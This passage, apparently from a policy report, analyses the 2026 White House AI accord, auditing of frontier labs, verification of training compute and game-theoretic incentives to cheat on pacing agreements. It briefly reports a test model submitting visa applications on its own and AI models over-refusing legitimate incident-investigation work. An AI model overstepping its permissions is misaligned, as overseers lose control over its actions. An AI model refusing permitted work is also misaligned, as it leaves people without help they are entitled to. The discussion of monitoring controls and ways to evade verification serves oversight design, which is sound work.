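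Suspicion of favouritism is already a problem in the Fable case. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by labelling the company a "supply chain risk", which kept military contractors from using its models for military work. After the June letter, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the government's break with the company. The jailbreak may have been the only reason for the export controls, but without a published standard that applies to every developer, the government has no good way to show that it would have treated OpenAI the same way.

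Allies and customers have had to plan around this uncertainty. According to Chatham House, the European Union lost its access to Mythos days after Anthropic offered it. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. The senators noted that the share price of one Chinese lab roughly doubled after the Fable shutdown. They added that Hugging Face had used a Chinese model to investigate the July break-in because American models kept refusing to help. Government pressure for stricter safeguards could make such refusals more common, as Anthropic's new classifier already blocks more legitimate work.

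The senators asked the administration for a process in which a company gets notice, can submit technical evidence, receives a decision by a deadline, and can appeal. The NSA could provide all of this without revealing any test questions. Anthropic wanted something similar on the night it switched off its models. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

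## Checking compliance: internal teams, auditors and measurement of training

In the autumn of 2026 the administration turned its attention from how companies release models to how they supervise models still in training, but it left that supervision to the companies. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed a short document that sets out four kinds of control and audit.

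News reports use two names for the same accord. Mascellino and Basu use its official name, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, and Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) use its subtitle, "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

### What the companies promised

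Each company that trains and deploys frontier models made four commitments:

1. It will run internal controls that monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, "around areas like" cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It will also ensure that its models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
2. It will empower an internal team to make sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
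3. It will bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls are operating as intended.
4. It will designate an independent committee of its board to oversee all this, receive reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and ensure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards and acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn these steps into law.

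Sundar Pichai signed the accord for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI (which the White House now lists as SpaceX) and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) relays reports that Zuckerberg wrote the text. According to the same article, Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign. Their absence from the signatories matters for checking compliance, because they have supplied much of the computing on which Anthropic and OpenAI train. In *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026), Microsoft has since asked for compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release, which goes beyond the accord.

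The accord covers training, which the August review framework mostly left out. But The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) notes that the accord states no consequences for a company that ignores it, and Trump called it "morally binding". None of the four commitments requires a company to publish an audit or send one to the government, and none gives an auditor or official the power to stop a training run. A company has to fix the problems its auditor finds, but it can keep the model running while it does so.

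The phrase "as intended" also limits what the audit covers. Accountants distinguish between whether a control is well designed and whether it works as designed, and the accord requires the auditor to assess only the second. Suppose a company intends its monitoring system to review one in every hundred sessions in which AI agents work unsupervised, and the system does so. The auditor would have to report that the control is operating as intended, even if an agent could break into another firm during an unreviewed session. A company with undemanding controls may therefore find it easier to pass.

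### The deadlines set in December

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when officials met representatives of the six companies and the White House published a schedule. Under that schedule, described in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical controls by 31 December 2026. Each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027.

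The first board review also has a January target, but the wording is softer. The companies "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by the end of the month to review compliance, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

The order of these steps is awkward. Each company hires its auditor a month before it must have standards for the auditor to apply. There is no fixed date for completing an audit, so the board committee may meet before it has one to read. Some delay is unavoidable, because a control has to run for a while before anyone can judge whether it works. But if Anthropic decided in January to start pretraining its next model, it would probably do so without a completed audit under the accord.

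The White House group responsible for all this is the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump announced on 4 October. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reported that director of national intelligence Jay Clayton and FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson would head it. Clayton is the chair, and Ferguson is one of three vice chairs. The group adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period to work out how the government should handle AI. That period ends on 12 February 2027, less than two weeks after the companies' last deadline.

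Clayton and the national cyber director run a working group on the accord, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Another vice chair, Emil Michael of the Defense Department, is to build a system for companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force has also asked the President's science advisers for a report on AI risks, with "model control and accountability" as one of the report's three subjects, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The October meeting did not cover new laws or rules.

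### Who checks whom

The accord creates a chain of checks from the internal team to the auditor to the board. The task force was added later. The table shows how each part would work if a company did only what it has promised.

| | Who appoints and pays | What it can see | Whom it must tell | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | The company | Potentially everything | The board committee | The company has to fix the problem, with no deadline |
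| External auditor | The company | Whatever its contract allows | The board committee | The same, and the auditor can resign in protest |
| Board committee | The board, which the shareholders elect | Reports from the team and the auditor | Nobody | The committee has to see that the company fixes the problem |
| Task force | The President | What the companies choose to report | The President | Public criticism, or the use of some other legal power |

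An internal team is best placed to notice a problem, but it may not be able to make anybody act. On the day the accord was signed, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face break-in. According to Duball, company emails showed executives pressing for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. The accord could help in a case like this, because the staff's reports would have to reach directors as well as executives. It would help more if the team could report to the directors without a manager's approval, but the accord leaves that decision to each company.

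#### How independent is the auditor?

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who may act as an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter qualifications, but the criticism is right. A company could keep its promise either by giving a large team of specialists months of access or by hiring a consultant for a week to check a few documents.

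Desai is particularly worried about firms that audit controls they helped to design, and about audits with a narrow scope. If an auditor examines only a company's protections against biological weapons, customers may read an accurate report as an endorsement of the whole model. Desai would require auditors to disclose their commercial relationships before they start, explain their methods, and submit their work to independent review. The companies could add these rules fairly easily at one of their regular meetings.

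A harder problem is that the company pays the auditor, and an auditor who wants the contract renewed has a reason to be lenient. US law reduces this problem for financial audits of listed companies by making a committee of the board, rather than managers, responsible for hiring and paying the auditor. The AI companies could likewise let their new board committees choose the safety auditor, and give the auditor a multi-year contract that managers can't cancel.

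They would also have to decide how thorough an audit should be. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, auditors spend a limited time examining particular systems. At the highest, they check continuously, with methods that should work even if the company is trying to deceive them. One of the lower levels might be enough for an ordinary safety audit, but an agreement to limit training would need something much closer to the highest, because a company that broke it would have a strong reason to hide the breach.

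Infrequent testing is a related problem. Desai welcomes a new service that combines a standard examination of security controls with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Quarterly tests would be frequent in accountancy, but a frontier company can train a new model and start using it between tests.

#### Directors and officials

The board committee is the only part of the chain that might be able to stop a model, because directors can give orders to managers. OpenAI said in 2024 that its board's safety committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The accord requires each signatory's committee to oversee, receive reports and ensure that problems are fixed, but it doesn't require that the committee be able to delay a release.

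A committee's independence also depends on who can replace its members. Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes at Meta, and Musk has long held a majority at SpaceX. Directors who blocked an important model at either company would be opposing the person who can remove them. They might do it anyway, but they are less independent than directors at a company where no single shareholder controls the vote.

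The government does not appoint the auditors, and the accord does not entitle it to their reports. CAISI can learn a good deal from its own tests of a model, but not whether the company's internal controls work. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, reports that the companies will communicate with the task force through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. This may be convenient for general discussions, but it would be better to let auditors report serious findings directly to officials, since an industry group has little reason to pass on bad news about its members quickly.

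The task force has taken up at least one incident. A State Department spokesman quoted in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) said that a model Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders then warned all AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". They did not say what they would do if a company ignored the warning. After the Fable shutdown, companies may well take this warning seriously, but it concerns incidents that somebody has already noticed. Officials who never see an audit can't tell whether a company is hiding a weakness that has not yet caused an incident.

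### METR's review of Anthropic

The non-profit METR had already begun to show that outsiders could examine a company's models, at least with the company's help, when Trump told reporters at the signing that it was very hard for an outsider to "get into these models". In November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The answer matters for any agreement to limit the rate of progress, because someone would have to measure that rate.

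Anthropic gave METR access to internal data. METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 on well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a clear way to score the result. It thought most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research. An outsider could have estimated how fast Anthropic's public models were improving by testing them one after another, but explaining the speedup would have been much harder without seeing how the company works.

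Readers of the report cannot check most of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the evidence could help other developers speed up. That is plausible, since a detailed account of how AI accelerates research would help anyone trying to do the same. But a company could give the same reason for withholding almost any evidence on the subject, and here the company under review decided what to remove.

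METR still published criticism, finding in a separate review that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". METR's estimate was about acceleration that had already happened. The two positions may be compatible, but outsiders would need the redacted evidence to judge how far they differ.

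The review went further than the accord requires in one respect, because the public could read its conclusions. METR has also said that for earlier evaluations it took no payment from the companies beyond free access and computing credits, so it depends on them less than a commercial auditor would. But Anthropic had chosen to cooperate, and METR could not make it act on the result. The delay to Anthropic's next pretraining run, announced later that month, was also the company's own decision.

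This arrangement would not be enough for a pacing agreement. If Anthropic and OpenAI had each promised to limit their rate of improvement, OpenAI would want to know whether METR's estimate was sound, but Anthropic wants to keep the evidence from competitors like OpenAI. A second evaluator could read the unredacted report under a duty of confidentiality and tell the other signatories only whether the evidence supports the conclusion and whether Anthropic had stayed within the limit.

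### Measuring a training run

An auditor under the accord could examine every safety control at a company without finding out how much training it had done. Checking compliance with a limit on training also requires finding out whether each declared run is the size the company claims and whether the company has done any undeclared runs.

The size of a declared run is mostly a matter of multiplication:

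compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × share of that speed in use × time

Nvidia's H100, a chip that went on sale in 2022, can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second in a number format common in training. Companies usually achieve perhaps 40% of that speed, because chips spend time waiting for data. At that rate, a company would need about 29,000 chips running for 100 days to reach the limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations mentioned earlier. Those chips would draw roughly 40 megawatts, including cooling, which is difficult to hide from an electricity supplier.

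An inspector can calculate an upper limit on the number of operations without trusting the company's figure for efficiency. If the company had 29,000 chips for 100 days, it cannot have performed more than 2.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in that format, even with perfect efficiency. The inspector must still know the type of chip and the number format, because newer chips are several times faster and less precise arithmetic is faster still.

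Companies already make this calculation to comply with regulation. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission when a model's training passes 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The executive order that Trump revoked in January 2025 had required reports to the US government at 10<sup>26</sup>. Signatories to an agreement could send the same figures to a shared auditor.

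The companies would have to agree on which computing counts toward the limit. Frontier models now gain much of their ability after pretraining, through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training reinforces what worked. Much of the computing goes into generating the attempts. If the limit covers only pretraining, a company can comply and use its extra chips for reinforcement learning. If it covers all training, the auditor has to distinguish a model generating attempts for training from one answering customers, and the two can look very similar from outside.

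### Finding a run that nobody declared

A company with 300,000 chips could divert 29,000 of them to a secret training run and still have more than 90% left for its customers. Counting its chips would not reveal this, so inspectors need some evidence of what the chips are doing.

Most research on checking compliance deals with treaties between countries. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) identified six largely independent approaches. One relies on security features built into AI chips, two on separate devices attached to the chips, and three on people, including whistleblowers. The paper concluded that states could eventually check compliance this way, but that many of the technologies had yet to be built or seriously tested. Checking companies within one country is easier in some ways, because the locations of their main data centres are known and the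 companies can agree to admit inspectors.

The readiness ratings below are a judgement about use in a voluntary agreement among US companies.

| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own training records | The size of declared runs | Runs that the company leaves out | **Ready** |
| Reports from cloud and chip suppliers | Who controls large numbers of chips | What the chips are computing | Ready if the suppliers agree |
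| Satellite images and power data | New data centres and large changes in use | Whether a site is training or serving customers | Ready, but imprecise |
| Inspection of data centres | The number, type and wiring of chips | What the chips did before the visit | Nearly ready, but somebody has to train and pay inspectors |
| Re-running samples of training | False records of a declared run | Runs that the company leaves out | Research stage for frontier models |
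| Devices that monitor network traffic | Large undeclared runs at a monitored site | Other sites, and training disguised as ordinary use | **Not ready** |
| Secure logs inside chips | Undeclared use of those chips | Tampering by an owner with physical access | **Not ready** |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret runs, false records and plans to cheat | Anything that only a few loyal people know | Ready, with patchy legal protection |

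Suppliers' reports are probably the best place to start. A cloud company knows which customer has rented a large group of connected chips and for how long, and a chip company knows where it has shipped its products. If a developer declares one run of 20,000 chips and its cloud company has rented it 60,000, the auditor can ask about the other 40,000. These reports are less useful when a developer is its own supplier. Google designs chips and runs its own data centres, so it would be reporting on itself. For Anthropic and OpenAI the records would be more independent, but some of the most useful ones belong to Amazon and Microsoft, which have not signed the accord.

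#### Inspecting the machines

Inspectors can confirm a supplier's figures by visiting a data centre and counting the chips, and they can also look at the wiring. To train one large model, thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly, whereas a much smaller group of chips can answer a customer's question. Inspectors could in principle install devices that record or limit the data traffic between groups of chips, so that a company could serve its customers but not train a large model. But researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere have developed ways to train with much less communication, and reinforcement learning already needs less of it, so a traffic limit that works now might not work in two years.

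A different method checks whether the company's records of a training run are true. Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that developers save copies of a model's weights at intervals during training. An inspector would later pick some of these intervals at random. For each one, the inspector would start from the copy saved at the beginning, repeat that part of the training with the same data, and check whether the result matches the copy saved at the end.

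If a company divides its training run into 1,000 intervals and falsifies the records of 50, an inspector who re-runs 50 intervals at random has about a 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or 8%, chance of missing all the false ones. The check uses about 5% of the original run's compute, which for a frontier model is expensive but not out of the question. The same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips, so the inspector has to allow some tolerance, which a company could exploit to cheat. The inspector also needs to use the company's weights and data, its most valuable secrets, and would probably have to work on a sealed machine in the company's building.

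Re-running cannot reveal a training run that has no records. Shavit therefore wanted chips to keep occasional logs of what they were training, so that inspectors could compare a sample of chips with the declared runs. Recent Nvidia chips have security features that can prove to a remote user what mode they are running in. But those features were meant to protect a customer's data in someone else's data centre, whereas inspectors under a pacing agreement would be checking on the chips' owner. In October 2025, academic researchers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from the protected areas of Intel and AMD processors, in an attack called TEE.fail. They then defeated Nvidia's proof as well. Until chips can resist an owner with tools and time, inspectors should treat the chips' logs as helpful but not conclusive evidence.

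#### Limits that chips can't measure

Some limits that companies have proposed have little to do with the amount of compute. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period, for example, allows safety research but not capability research with the new model, and the same chips could be used for either. To check compliance, an evaluator would have to read the logs of who used the model and for what, and talk to the researchers. The evaluators Amodei proposed, who would have employee-like access, could do this if the company keeps complete logs and cannot edit them.

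A trigger based on dangerous capabilities also depends on access, because the auditor needs to test the strongest version of the model inside the company and confirm that it is the strongest. Otherwise, a company could offer an earlier checkpoint for testing. Re-running a small part of the training could show which checkpoint came last in a declared run.

#### Employees who know

A frontier training run involves many people, including those who prepare the data, maintain the chips and pay the electricity bill. A company that wanted to conceal a run would have to keep all of them quiet or mislead most of them. Whistleblowers are therefore among the most useful sources of evidence, and relying on them requires no new hardware. They can also explain what a company intended, which is often the hardest thing to establish from records.

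The law protects only some of the employees who might report a breach. California's 2025 law on frontier AI forbids retaliation against employees who report a serious danger from a catastrophic risk or a violation of that law, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel for internal reports. But its special protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A technician who noticed unusual activity on 29,000 chips might not qualify. Even a safety researcher might not be protected for reporting that the company had broken a private agreement to pause, because doing so is not necessarily illegal or dangerous.

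Signatories could close much of this gap themselves. They could promise in every employment contract that no confidentiality clause applies to reports made to the shared auditor, extend the promise to contractors and the staff of cloud companies, and let the auditor interview employees without a manager present. These steps would cost very little compared with new chips or a permanent inspectorate. If a company refused to include such a clause, its rivals would also have reason to doubt its figures.

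## Why companies would keep or break the agreement

Even good inspectors take time to discover a secret training run, so a company that has promised to slow down can profit from one in the meantime. Whether it keeps its promise depends largely on how much it could gain before anyone noticed and how much it would lose afterwards. Economists study promises like this as repeated games, in which the same players face the same choice month after month and can react to what the others did.

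### A simple model of the choice

Suppose several AI companies have agreed to limit their training. While they all comply, each earns a steady profit. A company that secretly breaks the limit earns more, because its models improve faster than its rivals' and it wins some of their customers. After some months the others find out and stop complying too. From then on they all earn less than they did under the agreement, because they spend more on training and compete harder on price.

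Cheating brings extra profit early and losses only later, so a company will cheat if it cares little about the future or expects to go undetected for a long time.

In symbols, let C be a company's monthly profit when all comply, D its profit while it cheats unseen, and P its profit after the agreement collapses, with D > C > P. Let k be the detection lag, the number of months before the others find out. The discount factor δ is what a dollar of profit due next month is worth to the company today, so if δ is 0.95, that dollar is worth 95 cents. A company that always complies expects profits worth C/(1 − δ) today. A company that starts cheating now expects D for k months and P from then on, which is worth

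[D(1 − δ<sup>k</sup>) + Pδ<sup>k</sup>] / (1 − δ)

Complying pays at least as well as cheating when

δ<sup>k</sup> ≥ (D − C) / (D − P)

If C = 10, D = 16 and P = 6, the right-hand side is 6/10, or 0.6. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates of any company's profits. With δ at 0.95, the left-hand side is 0.63 for a detection lag of nine months and just under 0.6 for ten, so the agreement holds for lags of up to nine months.

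Suppose there is also a 10% chance each month that the race ends, perhaps because one company gets so far ahead that its rivals no longer matter. Future profits are less likely to arrive, so δ falls to 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, and the longest tolerable lag drops to three months. If outsiders also take business from the companies that have slowed down, cutting C to 8, the longest tolerable lag drops to one month.

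The companies could also agree on a penalty, F, which a cheat pays when the others catch it. The condition becomes

δ<sup>k</sup> ≥ (D − C) / (D − P + (1 − δ)F)

The factor 1 − δ turns a single payment into the equivalent monthly loss.

| Illustrative case | C | δ | Required δ<sup>k</sup> | Longest tolerable lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agreement | 10 | 0.95 | 0.60 | **9 months** |
| The race may also end, with a 10% chance each month | 10 | 0.855 | 0.60 | 3 months |
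| Outsiders also take business from signatories | 8 | 0.855 | 0.80 | **1 month** |
| The signatories add a penalty of 20 | 8 | 0.855 | 0.62 | 3 months |

A penalty of 20 is two and a half months' profit for a company earning 8 a month. If detection took six months and nothing else changed, the penalty would have to be about 73, or more than nine months' profit, for the agreement to hold. Detecting violations faster would probably cost less than raising the penalty that far.

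The example also suggests that the prospect of the race ending soon threatens the agreement more than impatient shareholders do. A δ of 0.95 is very impatient, since it makes a dollar due in a year worth only 54 cents today. A company with a more ordinary δ of 0.99 would tolerate a lag of 50 months in the basic case, but only four months if the race had a 10% chance of ending each month. That chance is high, equivalent to 72% over a year. At 3% a month, the company with a δ of 0.95 would tolerate six months. The agreement therefore depends heavily on whether executives believe the decisive period is close, and several say it is.

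### A cheat keeps its lead

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, analyse a richer version of this game. Two firms choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at a steady speed. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When the risk is low, the firms cannot sustain a slower pace. When the risk is intermediate, they can sustain one by threatening to race forever after any breach, but only if the detection lag is below some maximum.

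In this model, a company that cheats builds up a lead before its rival reacts, and the rival can't win it back because both are then racing at full speed. The simple model leaves out this lead. Including it should raise P, the profit after a collapse, for the company that cheated. If P is 8 instead of 6 in the basic case above, the tolerable lag falls from nine months to five. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies could benefit from revealing their internal progress before they release a model, for example through the embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed.

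The paper also finds that, unless the risk is very high, a race sustains itself however quickly the companies can detect cheating, because each company will race if it expects the others to. Better auditing makes an agreement possible, but the companies would still have to start trusting each other at about the same time.

The threat to race forever is also too severe for an agreement whose tests can give false alarms. A company could score badly through bad luck, or another could mistake a harmless burst of computing for cheating. In the basic case with a three-month lag, a more forgiving threat of six months of racing, followed by a return to the agreement, would be enough to deter cheating. But nobody could undo the progress the companies made in those six months.

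### Fear of an accident

The simple model assumes that a company cares only about profit and that cheating is no more dangerous than complying. If a secret training run might cause a disaster that ruins the cheating company along with everyone else, complying becomes more attractive.

Suppose, with the same illustrative profits and a δ of 0.95, that compliance is safe but each month of cheating or racing carries some chance of ending all profits. Once that chance exceeds about 3.2% a month, cheating is less profitable than complying, even for a company certain it will never be caught. Fudenberg and Koh likewise find that when the risk is high enough, firms can sustain a slower pace however long cheating takes to detect. But 3.2% a month is nearly a one in three chance of disaster within a year. For that risk to deter cheating, executives would have to believe their own company's training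 was that dangerous, and most companies that believed it would presumably have stopped already.

The game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has a similar structure. Two players who always develop safely can expect a total payoff of 59 each. Two who always develop unsafely can expect 68 each, multiplied by the chance of avoiding an accident. Both players therefore do better by always developing safely only if the accident risk over the whole race exceeds about 13%. Even then, developing unsafely gives a higher payoff in every round. The experiment found that falling behind led players to take more risks, which suggests that a company losing ground is the most likely to break an agreement.

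Fear of an accident also restrains a company less than it should, because each company counts only its own losses. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates this effect from the competition to lead the market. It models three labs during the period in which AI goes from automating software engineering in machine learning to surpassing human scientists in every field. Under the paper's assumptions, this period lasts 18 months if the labs race and 69 months if they follow a common rule that maximises their joint profits.

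The difference comes from how much added safety the labs would require to accept another month's delay. Under the common rule, they would accept it if it reduced the cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points. A racing lab would require a reduction of at least 8.3 points, 33 times as much. Most of the racing lab's threshold comes from the chance of winning customers from rivals.

If only one of the three labs slowed to the common rule's pace, the other two would slow only partly, and the reduction in risk would be 27% of what the rule could achieve. Gan also expects the September accord to leave the race as fast as before, because it does not limit how much computing a company uses to make its models more capable. If the audits led the labs to do more safety research, the labs would offset some of the added safety by going faster.

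These numbers depend on a 75% chance of catastrophe when the labs race at full speed, which is far higher than most experts would accept. With a 25% chance, competition for the market explains less of the speed. Gan also leaves out what the labs earn from customers along the way. The figures are best read as an argument about incentives, and that argument is convincing. A company can sincerely care about safety and still go much too fast, because it bears all the losses from its own delay and gets only part of the benefit.

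A company whose leaders value other people's safety for its own sake would behave better than either model predicts. Several founders of the leading labs say they value it this way. If they are right about themselves, the agreement would be much easier to sustain, provided each signatory also believes that the other companies' leaders share this value.

### Commercial pressure on the signatories

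Anthropic's preparations to sell shares provide the best evidence of what a slowdown might cost a signatory. Its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and it made its first quarterly operating profit in the second quarter, according to the Chinese business site 虎嗅网's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026). About 83% of its 2025 revenue came from usage charges. Customers who pay by usage can quickly switch to a better model, so C in the game could fall soon after the company slowed down.

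Anthropic's costs are much harder to reduce. 虎嗅网 puts its commitments to buy computing at more than $530 billion over the next eight to ten years, while Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts them at roughly $800 billion. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, writes that these commitments would squeeze Anthropic's margins if demand slowed.

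If Anthropic paused training, it could use its training chips to serve customers, which might even be more profitable for a while if every rival paused too. But if some rivals kept training, Anthropic would lose customers while still owing the same amount for computing.

Signs of this pressure appeared within a week of Amodei's September essay. The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026) reported that the company was considering a new model to counter the success of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Spending data in IT之家's *消息称Anthropic拟于IPO前推出新AI模型，应对GPT-6 Astra竞争压力* (2026) put Astra at about 13% of business spending on AI and Anthropic's Claude Fable at about 8%. Some investors were reassessing Anthropic's position as the leading supplier to businesses. Releasing a new model would not necessarily have broken a pacing agreement, because releasing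 a model is different from training a more capable one. But a company in that position would find it hard to stand by while a rival improved for nine months.

Customers may also punish a company just for promising restraint. Hornstein reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the two companies' pledges had unsettled some start-ups that depend on their models.

OpenAI's behaviour suggests the opposite. According to Berkowitz, Altman said in September that the company would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. A private company still has investors, but it does not have to explain missed targets to public shareholders every quarter.

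After Anthropic's share sale, its founders will jointly hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial interest in the company will generally elect a majority of the board, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The company is also a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Outside shareholders therefore can't simply vote to end a pause. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) rightly asks whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target, which nobody can know until the company misses one.

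In its S-1 filing, Anthropic warns investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also tells them that safety measures may slow its progress against competitors and affect its revenue growth (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month*). These warnings should make it harder for shareholders to complain about a delay later. But according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also claims in the filing that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. If so, a limit on using AI to build better AI would restrict the part of the business that Anthropic considers most important.

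#### Staff and the speed of research

Employees can give companies more reason to comply. Many of them signed the July statement on pacing, and in September researchers complained that the leading companies were too focused on racing while safety fell behind (Huo, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down*). A company that broke its promise might lose some of these people to a competitor, which would be a penalty even if the agreement contained none. A secret run is also likely to be detected sooner if staff object to it.

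Employee pressure to keep the agreement has limits. Employees often own shares, and those who feel most strongly may leave before the company does anything wrong. Staff can also oppose the agreement, since a researcher who wants to work on the most capable models may leave a company that has stopped building them.

AI-assisted research makes cheating more tempting. Axios reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's code by June. METR estimated that models are improving twice as fast as before. At that rate, a company that cheats for three months before it is caught can make as much progress as it once would have made in six. An audit schedule that was adequate when the companies signed may therefore become too slow. Faster research also makes a decisive lead seem closer, which lowers δ.

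### Outsiders and new entrants

In the example, outsiders did great damage by cutting C from 10 to 8, because they took business only from companies that had slowed down. If they had taken 2 a month from every company, including cheats and racers, the tolerable lag would have stayed at three months. Ordinary competition therefore doesn't threaten the agreement much, but losing customers *because* of compliance does.

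The agreement could fail if outsiders took even a small share of the signatories' profits. With a discount factor (δ) of 0.855 and a three-month detection lag, compliance stops paying once the profit from complying (C) falls from 10 to about 9.7, a loss of only 3%. If outsiders push C below the profit from racing openly (P), a company would rather race, and better detection would no longer keep it in the agreement.

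Chinese developers are the outsiders that American executives mention most. Many of them publish their models' weights, and Axios reported in July that these models were closing the gap with the American frontier. While signatories hold back, an open model that was six months behind can catch up with the best one on sale. An outsider that later joined the agreement could not withdraw the weights it had already published.

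Open publication may also discourage racing, though. Gan shows that if every lab published its findings about capabilities immediately, labs would slow down to the pace of the common rule because none of them could get ahead. In the simple game, free copies reduce D, the reward for cheating. Gan acknowledges that real releases come late, leave out private research, and also reach foreign rivals. If an open model trails the frontier by several months, a company still has a good reason to race for that lead.

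American companies that did not sign pose a different problem, because they can buy the best chips without an export licence and hire from the same pool of researchers as the signatories. If an agreement limited training, a company like Microsoft, which stayed out of the September accord, could gain on the signatories without breaking any promise.

New entrants may become more important the longer a slowdown lasts. If the compute needed to match a given model halves every year, a newcomer can reach a frontier that has stood still for two years with a quarter of the compute. It can also hire researchers frustrated by the pause. More competitors would also make the existing labs less willing to wait. In Gan's model, a racing lab demands a 5.0 percentage point reduction in hazard in return for a month's delay when there are two labs, 8.3 points when there are three and 10.6 when there are four.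 The increase is partly an effect of how the paper divides the hazard among labs, but it supports the common-sense view that an agreement among four companies is harder to keep than one between two.

Besides admitting newcomers on the same terms, the companies could allow signatories to speed up if an outsider gets close to the frontier. That would protect C but also let one reckless company set the pace for everyone.

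### Could suppliers keep outsiders out?

Few companies can supply the tens of thousands of chips that a frontier training run needs, so suppliers could in principle act partly as a licensing authority by refusing to serve developers that have not accepted the limits.

| Outsider | What could restrict its training | How well it would work |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese developer | US export rules on chips and remote computing | Partly, because of smuggling, existing stocks and Chinese chips |
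| US company with its own data centres | Refusal to sell it new chips | Poorly, because it already has many |
| US start-up that rents computing | Refusal by every large cloud company | Fairly well, if none of them breaks ranks |
| User of published weights | Almost nothing | **Very poorly** |

Suppliers would give up a lot of money by enforcing a limit against a large developer. According to 虎嗅网, Anthropic's computing agreements are worth about $114.5 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft. A developer of that size is one of a cloud company's largest customers. Refusing a small start-up would cost much less, so suppliers would probably be strictest with small companies, which matter least.

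They also face their own version of the game, because if Amazon refuses an outsider, Microsoft can take the contract, and each may expect the other to do so. Nvidia has more power than any single cloud company because it sells to nearly all of them. It signed the September accord, but the accord doesn't require it to refuse any customer. Google is in the most awkward position because it builds frontier models, designs its own chips and rents computing to a direct rival. If Google refused to serve a competitor, it would raise suspicion even if the reason was safety. If several companies refused together, they would risk an antitrust challenge for a group boycott.

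US chip rules would not fill this gap at home. They regulate exports, so they do not stop an American company from buying chips for a data centre in Texas. Their main target is China, which has faced restrictions on the most advanced AI chips since 2022.

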